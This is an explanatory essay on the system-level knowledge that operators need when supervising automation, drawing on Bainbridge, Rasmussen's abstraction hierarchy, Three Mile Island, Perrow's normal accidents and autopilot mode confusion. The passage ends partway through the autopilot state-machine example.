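# What human operators need to understand about the whole system when they supervise automation and AI

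## What an operator needs to know beyond the task at hand

In supervisory control, a machine acts and a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The term comes from power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, and it now also fits the work of people who watch over AI systems. Some give remote assistance, advising a driverless vehicle from a distance when it requests help. Others supervise coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and change software on a person's behalf. The operator is the person responsible for watching such a system and stepping in. The EU's AI Act calls this work "human oversight", and writers on AI often call the operator an "overseer".

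Operators often learn little beyond their own task. Many researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, think operators also need system-level knowledge: what a task is for, how it connects to the rest of the system, and what happens elsewhere when a part fails. This view is not easy to defend in every case, because such knowledge takes time to teach, people forget it, and some jobs may go well without it.

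Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reported on a workshop at which nine experts tried to define supervisory control. They defined it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, and they described two forms. In one, the computer closes the control loop itself. Sensors repeatedly measure the process, the computer compares each measurement with a target, and motors or valves act on the difference, while the person makes occasional adjustments. In the other, the computer turns a person's broad command into detailed actions and condenses raw data into a display. In both forms, the operator learns about the process mostly through the computer.

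### A pump and two operators

In a hypothetical data hall, 20 cabinets of computers run a hospital's records, and each cabinet gives off 10 kilowatts of heat. A pump drives cold water from a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) to cooling coils in the hall, and the warmed water flows back. A controller adjusts the pump's speed to keep the hall at 25°C. The control room has one light for the pump, which is green when the pump runs and red when it has stopped.

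Two operators work alternate shifts. Ines has learned one rule: if the light is red, restart the pump. Karl knows that rule too, but he can also say what the pump is for, what depends on it and how long the hall can run without it. He gets the time from a rough calculation. The cabinets weigh about 20 tonnes, and warming that much metal by one degree takes around 10,000 kilojoules. The computers switch themselves off at 37°C, 12 degrees above normal, and together they put out 200 kilojoules of heat a second. So:

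time = heat capacity × permitted rise ÷ heat load = 10,000 × 12 ÷ 200 = 600 seconds

That is ten minutes. A real hall heats unevenly and some cabinets would reach their limit sooner, so Karl treats ten minutes as the maximum. The formula also shows that he can double the time by shutting down half the computers.

On most days, an operator needs to know only the task at hand. When the pump stops and the light turns red, whoever is on shift restarts it. Ines, who trained for an afternoon, does this as well as Karl.

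### Bainbridge's argument

The classic case for teaching operators more than their immediate task starts from the work that automation leaves to people. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, and argued that automating a plant may expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them.

She argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The designer's own errors then cause trouble, and the operator is left with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought much about how to support the person doing them. Broadly, the operator has to check that the automation works and take over, or fetch someone who can, when it does not.

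Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After years of only monitoring, an expert may perform like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the plant needs unusual actions and the operator needs more skill than average.

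Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people don't use it often. Bainbridge held that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only through use and feedback. Trainees mostly don't retain classroom theory without practical exercises, because they have no framework that gives it meaning. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. A lecture on heat and water would be the easiest remedy, but it would not give Ines the working knowledge that Karl has.

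An operator who controls a process by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act suddenly doesn't have this picture, and in the computer hall there is no time to build it, because the cabinets last less than a quarter of an hour.

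Bainbridge thought monitoring might be the worse job, even though it looks easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper difficulty is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant's owners installed it to make those decisions faster or better than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners thought inadequate, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

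Automation takes away the easy parts of the work, leaves the rare hard ones, and removes the daily practice that would prepare operators for them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators of a pump that stops every week get practice on the job, but if it stops only once in six years, someone has to pay for training to replace that practice.

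She argued that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults, because a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, and employers expect operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

Her paper also identifies cases where an operator's understanding doesn't matter. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and nobody should build the plant if no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Understanding matters most when the operator has minutes to act and stopping is expensive, which describes the computer hall fairly well.

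*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies and knowledge of industry, not on an experiment of its own, and it qualifies its most famous conclusion with "perhaps" and "may". It has still been widely influential. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, on the ground that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively. A recent essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's observations to office work in which AI agents act and a person monitors them.

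*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, and that they use training, procedures, design and automation to control it. Yet few of those remedies would work unless people adapted them to circumstances. When Karl departs from the restart rule because it does not fit the situation, a manager who measures compliance will record an error.

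### Terms for knowing and losing track

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of what is going on. The most widely used model, Mica Endsley's, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. If the flow of cooling water drops by half, Karl sees the reading at level 1. At level 2 he understands that heat now enters the hall faster than the water removes it. At level 3 he projects that the computers will start switching off in about twenty minutes. Researchers still argue over how to measure SA and how much the concept explains.

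A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. Ines's model of the cooling system consists of a light and a button. Karl's includes the water, the heat and the computers. A mental model lasts from one shift to the next, while SA concerns the present moment. But Karl's SA depended on his model, because he needed it to get from a flow reading to "twenty minutes".

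A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input or event. The pump's controller has two modes. In automatic mode it speeds the pump up when the room warms, and in manual mode it holds whatever speed someone last set.

Mode confusion means believing that a machine is in one mode when it is in another, or misunderstanding what its mode does. Karl might assume the controller is in automatic when a technician has left it in manual after a repair. Or he might know it is in manual but wrongly believe that manual mode still speeds up the pump in an emergency. A clearer label on the panel would correct the first mistake but not the second.

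An automation surprise is an action, or a failure to act, that the operator of an automated system did not expect. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) concluded from their studies of airline pilots that surprises are most likely when three conditions occur together: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user's mental model has gaps, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also found that crews usually noticed these surprises from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays, which could leave little time to recover.

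The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes it hard for someone monitoring automation to take over from it. This problem follows from Bainbridge's argument. After two quiet years, even Karl may forget which valve to close, though he may still remember that the loop has valves.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and overlook evidence against it. Ines shows this bias if she sees a green light and a rising thermometer reading and decides that the thermometer must be broken.

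Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller correcting for a drift may mask a failure until it is beyond control. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) includes such a case among its 37 failures. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 near California lost its rightmost engine and began to roll to the right. The autopilot steered left to compensate. The pilot had his hands off the controls while he tried to diagnose the engine, and he didn't notice that the control wheel had turned, one of the few signs of how much the autopilot was compensating. Eventually the nose pitched down and the right wing dropped. He took manual control, recovered at 9,500 feet and landed safely. The review attributes the event to fatigue and boredom, forgotten training and a lack of instrument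 indications, so a gap in knowledge was at most one cause among several.

### From parts to purpose

The means-ends hierarchy, or abstraction hierarchy, developed by Jens Rasmussen at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, describes Karl's advantage over Ines more exactly than "he understands the system". *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) traces the hierarchy to work on nuclear plant reliability that began in the 1960s. The Risø group reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that designers had not or could not have anticipated. The group therefore wanted a way to describe a plant that would help with unanticipated faults.

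Each level of the hierarchy describes the whole system in different terms. Vicente and Rasmussen give five levels for process plants and expect the number to vary in other fields.

| Level | What it describes | In the computer hall |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keeping the hospital's records available |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | As much heat leaves the hall as enters it; as much water returns as goes out |
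| Generalised function | The basic functions of the plant | Circulating water, removing heat |
| Physical function | Components and their connections | Pump, pipes, valves, coils, chiller |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | The grey pump in the basement, next to the branch valves |

An operator can read up the table to see why something is done and down it to see how. The pump runs to circulate water, which carries heat away so that the hospital can reach its records. There is often more than one way to achieve a goal. For example, the hall stays cool if the pump moves more heat out or if the computers produce less. Ines's rule is near the bottom of the table, so it involves only a light and a button and offers no alternative.

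The links between levels also help an operator narrow a search. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example, someone repairing a television first works out which function has failed, such as the power supply, and examines only the components that serve it. An ordinary parts list doesn't help with this because it doesn't group parts by function.

Their main argument concerns faults that nobody foresaw. A working system keeps certain relations between its variables, simply because of how its builders made it, and a fault breaks at least one of them. An operator who can see every variable in a relation can therefore detect a fault without ever having met it before. For the cooling loop, one such relation is:

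heat removed = water flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise = 8 kg/s × 4.2 × 6°C ≈ 200 kW

Suppose the computers still draw 200 kilowatts and the flow is still 8 kilograms a second, but the water comes back only 3 degrees warmer. The loop is then removing only half the heat the computers produce. Karl may not know why, but he knows that something is wrong and roughly how long he has. He needs all three readings to know this. Without the power reading, he could not rule out that the computers had become less busy.

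Vicente and Rasmussen meant the hierarchy to guide display design, and they caution that putting information on a screen does not guarantee that anyone will notice it or read it correctly. As psychological evidence for the hierarchy, they cite studies in which researchers matched the recorded reasoning of chess masters, programmers, repair technicians and nuclear operators to levels of this kind. Most of these people started at a high level and worked down to the details. The studies are decent evidence about how skilled people think, but they leave open whether teaching the levels to novices makes them skilled.

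The theory also does not prove that the operator must be the one who understands the system. Vicente and Rasmussen rely on the control theory principle that a complex system needs a complex controller, but they grant that the designer, the machine or the operator may handle the complexity. An automatic leak detector would handle some of it for Karl. He must deal with whatever the designer and the machine have not.

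### Listing failures in advance

Designers use a standard method called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out what can break. (A "failure mode" is a way of failing, unrelated to the modes of a controller.) A team divides the system into components and lists the ways each one can fail. For each failure, the team records the likely cause, the effect nearby, the effect on the whole system, how someone could notice it, and the response. A few rows for the hall, without the causes, might look like this.

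| Failure | Effect nearby | Effect on the hall | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump motor stops | No flow | Computers switch off within ten minutes | Red light | Restart |
| Filter clogs | Controller speeds up the pump to compensate | None at first, then slow warming | Pump speed creeps up while the light stays green | Clean the filter |
| Pipe splits | Water escapes and an automatic valve refills the loop | None at first, then loss of cooling and water near live cabinets | Refill meter runs; later, red light | Close off the branch before restarting |

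Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to set priorities. A stopped motor might get 7 × 5 × 1 = 35, with a 1 for detection because the red light makes it easy to notice. A split pipe is rarer but more severe and harder to spot, so it might get 9 × 2 × 8 = 144 and would go to the top of the list.

The full analysis for a real plant can run to hundreds of rows, sorted by component for the engineers who wrote it. An operator in trouble starts with a symptom, so a usable version would begin with the symptom, list the failures that could produce it, and give the time available and the first safe action. Ines's rule is one row of this table with the effects left out, and it stops working when two failures show the same symptom.

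Even a good FMEA table can miss combinations of failures, because FMEA usually takes failures one at a time, and the table contains only what the team thought of. Vicente and Rasmussen cite the task force that studied the Three Mile Island reactor accident, which pointed out that designers plan for a representative selection of events, never a complete list. Vicente and Rasmussen sort events into familiar ones, unfamiliar ones that designers anticipated, and unfamiliar ones that nobody anticipated. The restart rule handles familiar stoppages and a failure table extends to the unfamiliar events that were anticipated, but the operator has to improvise when nobody anticipated the event.

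### A fault that the rule makes worse

One night a pipe splits on the branch that feeds half the cabinets. At first the refill valve replaces the lost water, the pump keeps running and the light stays green. Then the split widens and the valve cannot keep up. Pressure at the pump's inlet falls, a safety cut-out stops the pump before it runs dry, and the light turns red.

If Ines is on shift, she restarts the pump. The refill valve has restored a little pressure by now, so the pump runs and the light turns green. For about a minute the pump forces water out through the split towards live electrical equipment, and then it cuts out again. She restarts it again, as her employer taught her. Each restart spills more water while the hall keeps heating up.

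Karl sees the same red light and asks why the pump stopped. He knows that low inlet pressure triggers the cut-out and that an intact loop should rarely need refilling, so he looks at the refill meter and finds it spinning. He leaves the pump off and has the computer staff shut down the cabinets on the damaged branch, which stretches his ten minutes towards twenty. Then he goes to the basement, closes the two valves on that branch and restarts the pump for the other half of the hall.

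A fair objection to this story is that the employer could give Ines a second rule: if the pump stops twice, leave it off and call for help. That would deal with this leak and cost far less than training her to Karl's standard. A rule can handle almost any fault that someone has anticipated. The case for system-level knowledge therefore rests on the faults that the rules don't cover, and their number and severity vary greatly from one system to another.

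### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Saying that an operator "did not understand the system" can mean at least four things.

The operator may not know the purpose of the task. Ines thinks her job is to turn a red light green, so she cannot tell that restarting the pump now works against the pump's purpose.

The operator may not know which parts of the system supply the task and which rely on it. Ines has never heard of the refill valve and would not think to ring the people who run the computers.

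Even a well-taught operator may not know the current state of the system, including which mode its automation is in. If the refill meter were behind a locked door, Karl would suspect a leak but be unable to confirm it.

Or the operator may not know what a failure will cause elsewhere, or how soon. Without the ten-minute figure, Karl could not tell whether he had time to walk to the basement.

These gaps can occur separately, and they call for different remedies. Purpose, place and consequences change slowly, so an employer can teach them in advance, though Bainbridge warns that unused knowledge fades. Experiments are needed to show whether this teaching is worthwhile. Knowledge of the current state goes out of date within minutes, so it has to come from displays, colleagues or taking part in the work rather than from a course. A refill meter in the control room would have settled Karl's doubt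 at once, but Ines would not have known what the number meant.

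## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators trained in procedures but not in how the plant behaved

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open, and part of its core melted. The crew could have stopped the leak from the control room at any time, but for more than two hours they did not know about it, and they cut back the emergency water that would have replaced what was lost.

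President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, and it reported that October. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also made its own inquiries. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, although the roughly two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

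### Pressure, water level and the pressurizer

In a pressurized-water reactor, water flows past the fuel and carries its heat to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The water around the fuel reaches more than 300°C but has to stay liquid, so the plant holds it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The fuel still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat, at first several per cent of full power. Fuel that is no longer under water can overheat and melt.

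Whether the water stays liquid depends on pressure and temperature together:

margin to boiling = boiling point at the present pressure − temperature of the water

At 150 atmospheres water boils at about 343°C, so water at 319°C is 24 degrees below boiling. At 92 atmospheres it boils at about 306°C, so the same water would already have partly turned to steam.

A tall tank called the pressurizer, connected to the reactor's cooling loop, kept the pressure steady. It held water with a cushion of steam on top, which compressed to absorb the change when the water in the loop expanded. Operators also used the pressurizer's level gauge to judge how much water they had. The NRC explains that the reactor vessel had no level gauge of its own because it was always full in normal operation. An adequate level in the pressurizer therefore meant that the core was covered, as long as there was no steam elsewhere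 in the loop.

### The first eight minutes

The accident began 36 seconds after 4 a.m., when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor shut down about eight seconds later. With less heat leaving the loop, the pressure rose and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough that the control system commanded the valve to close, but it stuck open.

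The panel light for that valve went out. The light showed whether the valve's electrical actuator had power, not the valve's position, so a dark light meant only that the command to open had ended. The crew took it to mean that the valve was closed, as most people would, and on other days that had been true. Someone who knew how the light was wired would have had reason to look for another sign of the valve's position.

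The crew also had a problem with the backup pumps that feed the steam generators. An operator saw that the pumps were running, but someone had left valves shut on both lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the delay made little difference to the outcome, except that it distracted the crew when they had the least attention to spare.

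After about two minutes, falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an emergency system that forces water into the loop at around 1,000 gallons a minute. This automatic response was correct for a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising fast, and about two and a half minutes later the operators shut down one injection pump and throttled the other until little water was going in.

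Edward Frederick, one of the operators, told the Kemeny Commission that the rising level had made him think too much water was being injected and the system was about to "go solid". A solid system is full of water, with no steam cushion. Water barely compresses, so a small change in temperature then changes the pressure a lot, which can damage pipes and valves. Under their training and written procedures, the crew were supposed to avoid going solid. In the situations they had practised, level and pressure also rose and fell together, because extra water squeezes the steam and raises both, while a leak from a pipe lowers both.

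When the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, steam escapes through the open valve, the pressure falls, and water from the rest of the loop surges up towards the opening. At about five and a half minutes, the pressure at Three Mile Island had fallen to roughly 92 atmospheres and the water was at about 306°C, so it was at its boiling point. Steam formed in the loop and pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the level gauge read high while the reactor was emptying. The NRC wrote in a bulletin to other plants soon afterwards that the level reading had apparently led the operators to stop injecting water too early, when there were already substantial voids (pockets of steam) in the system.

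This decision damaged the core, and the crew would have decided differently had they known that the level gauge measures the water in the loop only while that water is not boiling. With a printed table of boiling points, they could have told from their pressure and temperature readings whether it was boiling. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays to show this kind of relation.

### Two more hours

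Other signs of a leak reached the control room. At 4:11 an alarm indicated that water was collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. At about 4:15 a safety disc burst on the tank that received the discharge from the relief valve, but the gauges for that tank were on the back of the main panels, out of the operators' view. The pipe leading from the valve was hot, but the operators discounted this because the valve had been leaking slightly, and the pipe had been hot, for weeks. Over a hundred alarms had gone off in the first minutes, with nothing to distinguish the urgent ones from the trivial ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind.

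Shortly after 5 a.m. the four large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators turned off two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. Again they had a good reason, since violent vibration can destroy a pump or crack the pipe attached to it. They expected natural circulation to keep the water moving, because hot water rises and cool water sinks. But the mixture of steam and water had been carrying heat away from the fuel, and once the pumps stopped, steam blocked the natural circulation. An operator who knew that steam makes these pumps vibrate could have recognized the shaking as one more sign that the water in the loop was boiling.

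A second valve, the block valve, was upstream of the relief valve, and an operator could shut it from the control room if the relief valve failed. Someone shut it at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve by telephone, and Frederick credited a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. He also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The leak stopped, but the crew did not turn injection back up for nearly another hour, which suggests they still did not understand what the leak had done.

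The Kemeny Commission estimated that more than a third of the loop's water escaped in the first 100 minutes. It also judged that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the injection pumps running.

That finding can be used on either side of the argument about training. The crew did not understand the plant, and that ruined the reactor. But the reactor would also have been saved if a crew that understood nothing had left the controls alone, if the valve had had an accurate indicator, or if a rule had forbidden anyone to cut injection while the water was near boiling. The accident shows clearly that people who are free to override automation can do harm if they know only their own procedures. It is weaker evidence that teaching them more was the only remedy, or the cheapest one.

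### What the Kemeny Commission found

The training at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standards, and its candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. The Commission concluded that the standards were too low. Training might have been adequate for normal operation, but it gave too little attention to serious accidents, and even senior operators lacked the depth of understanding to cope with an accident this confusing. A candidate could fail the emergency procedures section of the examination and still pass if their average score was high enough.

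Crews practised at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, on a simulator that did not copy their own control room. Before the accident, the simulator could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure. Practice on it would have strengthened the belief that misled the crew, that level and pressure always move together.

The Commission criticised the control room for its hidden gauges, its misleading valve light and alarms that did not separate important signals from unimportant ones. It found the loss-of-coolant procedures so confusing that an operator could read them as supporting what the crew did. It wanted training to focus on how a reactor works and on diagnosing complicated faults. It blamed the plant's owner, the manufacturer and the NRC as well as the four men on shift.

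### Davis-Besse, 1977

The same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at a reactor of the same make. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at about 9 per cent of full power when a false signal cut off the water to one of its steam generators. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (SFRCS is a feedwater safety system and RCS is the reactor's cooling loop) reports that the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. The operator shut the reactor down, and within six minutes the water in the loop had reached boiling point. The water level in the pressurizer rose to its maximum.

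This crew also cut back injection. They then realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, according to the Kemeny Commission, or about 25, according to the NRC. The reactor had been at low power, so there was little decay heat in the fuel, and the core was unharmed. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, defends the Pennsylvania crew in a blog post titled *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. His experience makes him better placed than most to make that argument.

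Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood what had happened. One of them, Joseph Kelly, asked in November 1977 whether the company should warn its customers about cutting off injection. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote in February 1978 that the core would quite possibly have been uncovered if the plant had been at full power. He proposed that operators leave injection on until they had established that the water was safely below boiling point. Colleagues worried that this might make systems go solid. Departments passed the question back and forth, and by March 1979 the company had sent out no instruction.

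The regulator did tell the industry about the event, but in a form that hid its importance. An NRC notice listed it under "valve malfunctions" and recorded that the pressure had dropped from about 154 atmospheres to 60 in about 21 minutes. Readers at other plants would have learned that a valve had broken and might have checked their own, but the useful lesson was that trained operators had turned off water the reactor needed because a level reading was high.

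### What the remedies were meant to supply

The NRC and the industry made many changes after 1979, including to equipment, inspection and emergency planning. Four of these changes directly concern what operators know.

The most original change was a new kind of emergency procedure. Under the old event-based procedures, an operator decided what had gone wrong, such as a broken steam pipe or a leak from the reactor, and then followed the instructions for that event. A crew that made the wrong diagnosis would carefully follow the wrong instructions. Symptom-based procedures start from the instrument readings and direct the crew to protect a short list of functions, whatever the cause. In the version that Westinghouse's customers adopted, these functions include stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping somewhere for the heat to go and keeping enough water in the loop. For core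 cooling, the crew checks how far the water is below its boiling point. If the margin is too small, they keep injecting water, even if the pressurizer is full and the leak is unexplained.

Symptom-based procedures put some of the missing system-level knowledge into the document itself, because their writers have already worked out which functions matter most and which readings can be trusted to show them. Crews therefore have less to diagnose before they act, but they still have to judge whether the procedure fits the case. Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis tested this for the NRC in a study published in 1994, in which professional crews used these procedures in simulated emergencies chosen to be hard to interpret. One was a leak from the reactor's high-pressure loop into a low-pressure system outside the reactor building. The crews followed the steps, but they also had to work out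 for themselves what the readings meant, notice when a step did not suit the situation, and get to the part of the procedures that would help.

The second remedy was a simulator for each plant. The NRC's 1987 rules in effect required operators to take their tests on a simulator that matched their own control room, or on an approved substitute. Simulator practice gives operators the feedback that Bainbridge thought necessary for working knowledge, and lets them see level and pressure stop moving together before they face it in the real plant.

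The NRC also required a shift technical adviser with an engineering degree or equivalent education and special training in how the plant responds to accidents. The adviser was not to operate the controls, and so was free to check whether the crew's explanation accounted for all the readings. This gave crews access to someone who understood the plant without waiting for every operator to be retrained. It also meant that a plant could rely on one person for this knowledge, who might be junior to the people he was advising. From 1985 the NRC let plants combine the job with that of a senior operator.

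The safety parameter display came last, a screen that gathers the few readings that show the state of the core, the cooling loop and the reactor building. It was meant to let the crew see the plant's state at a glance instead of piecing it together from instruments spread along many metres of panel. Plants also corrected the misleading light. According to the NRC's *Issue 125*, crews at every American pressurized-water reactor can now use an acoustic monitor, which detects the sound of flow in the pipe beyond the relief valve, to check whether the valve has closed.

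### Whether they worked

An early test came at Crystal River in Florida on 26 February 1980, with the reactor at full power. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* reports that a short circuit cut the power to many of the instruments. The fault also opened the relief valve and held it open. Pressure fell, injection started, and about 70 per cent of the affected instruments were dead or gave wrong readings. The operator decided he did not have enough information to justify stopping injection, so he left it on. The pressurizer filled completely, a safety valve lifted and a disc burst on the drain tank. The crew in Pennsylvania had been trying to avoid these consequences, which were far less serious than a melted core.

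The NRC called the decision correct, and it is the best evidence that the lesson of 1979 had reached a control room. It doesn't show that deeper teaching was responsible, because the new simulators did not yet exist and the NRC had ordered plants of this make, in the weeks after the accident, to keep injection running unless specified conditions were met. The operator may have understood why a full pressurizer doesn't prove that the core is covered, or he may have been following the improved rule.

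The remedies worked less well at Davis-Besse on 9 June 1985, when the plant lost all the water to its steam generators for several minutes. The relief valve stuck open again, and this time an operator shut the block valve as a precaution. But two remedies that had been in force for years, the safety display and the technical adviser, contributed almost nothing. The display was out of order, and the adviser, who was not required to be in the control room, arrived too late to help much. The crew recovered by restarting pumps by hand.

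No American commercial reactor has had a partial meltdown since 1979. The NRC says the changes as a whole significantly improved safety, which is plausible, but nobody can tell from that record what effect operator training had, because plants also got more reliable valves, better automatic shutdown and more inspectors in the same years, and meltdowns were already rare.

### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the search for better-trained operators was partly a mistake. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will produce accidents whatever their operators know, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that people cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so fast, and with so little slack,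 that people have no time to work out what is happening. A university is complex, but its problems can usually wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow called its accidents "normal" because the design makes them bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example. Within 13 seconds, the feedwater pumps, the shut valves, the relief valve and its light had all failed or misled the crew, though each fault was small by itself. One gauge suggested too much water and another suggested too little. Perrow considered it hindsight to say the crew should have known which to believe. He thought more instruction would help with combinations of failures that somebody had already thought of, but there are too many others. Adding safety devices might even make matters worse, since each is one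 more part that can interact with the rest. He also saw a contradiction in how such plants must be run. Because they are tightly coupled, staff must strictly obey central orders, but the plants are also so complex that people on the spot must be free to think. He did not believe an organisation could have both, and he recommended giving up nuclear power.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that ought to have had many accidents and did not. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin spent long periods with air traffic controllers, electricity companies and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. They found organisations doing what Perrow had thought impossible. On a carrier, rank governs routine work, but when things get difficult authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck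 can stop a landing. Crews train continually, and their superiors reward them for reporting their own mistakes. In a paper on flight decks, Karl Weick and Roberts (1993) emphasised the importance of people understanding how their own jobs fit with everyone else's. On this account, no single operator has to understand the whole system, because knowledge of it can be spread across a crew whose members watch and correct one another.

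The reply is limited because the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and then described their habits, which doesn't show how many others had the same habits and failed. Carrier crews also launch and recover aircraft thousands of times a year, whereas a reactor crew may never face a serious leak outside the simulator. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who began with some sympathy for the optimists, examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near-accidents, backup systems that created new dangers, and officers who concealed errors to protect their units. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better.

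Perrow's account fits Three Mile Island less well than he supposed. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in 2001 that the accident had ordinary causes in management, including warnings that nobody acted on. The strongest of these was Davis-Besse, where the interaction that Perrow thought beyond comprehension had already happened and a crew had sorted it out in under half an hour. Dunn had also described both the danger and a workable rule more than a year before the accident. In Perrow's defense, Dunn's memo did not stand out in 1978 among the many technical concerns in a large company. The engineers who hesitated over it were worried about a real hazard, the same one the operators had in mind when they reduced the water flow.

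## Airliner cockpits: pilots who lost track of what the automation was doing

An airliner's automation changes its own modes in flight, so pilots have to keep track of the automation as well as the aircraft. The operators who misread the plant at Three Mile Island had controls that mostly stayed where they had put them. Many in the aviation industry began to take mode changes seriously as a problem after an Airbus A300 crashed on its approach to Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) calls it the accident cited most often in discussions of mode confusion. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot had contributed to the crash.

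### A climb that did not stop

A harmless case from a simulator shows more clearly how such confusion arises. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and Everett Palmer of NASA described what went wrong on one mission. Rushby (2002) retells and analyses the case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

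The autopilot had separate settings for how the aircraft climbed and the altitude where it levelled off. In vertical speed mode it climbed at a rate the pilot set on a wheel, and in airspeed mode it climbed at whatever rate kept the airspeed constant. Neither mode had an altitude limit, so the pilot set a target altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture. When the aircraft came near the target, the autopilot switched itself into another mode that levelled it off smoothly, and then into altitude hold.

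The crew had abandoned a landing and were flying level at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 as the target and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. Just after passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the airspeed button. Three seconds later the autopilot began levelling off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, and the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said. He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

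He was wrong about the cause. The capture had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it when it started to level off. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, set out the autopilot's logic beside a simpler version that a pilot might reasonably believe. They wrote each as a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Slightly simplified, the pilot's version is:

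- No limit → pilot arms the capture → limit set
- Limit set → pilot changes how the aircraft climbs → limit set
- Limit set → aircraft reaches the target → holding altitude

The autopilot's version has one more state and two more transitions:

- No limit → pilot arms the capture → armed
- Armed → pilot changes how the aircraft climbs → armed
- Armed → aircraft comes near the target → levelling off
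- Levelling off → aircraft reaches the target → holding altitude
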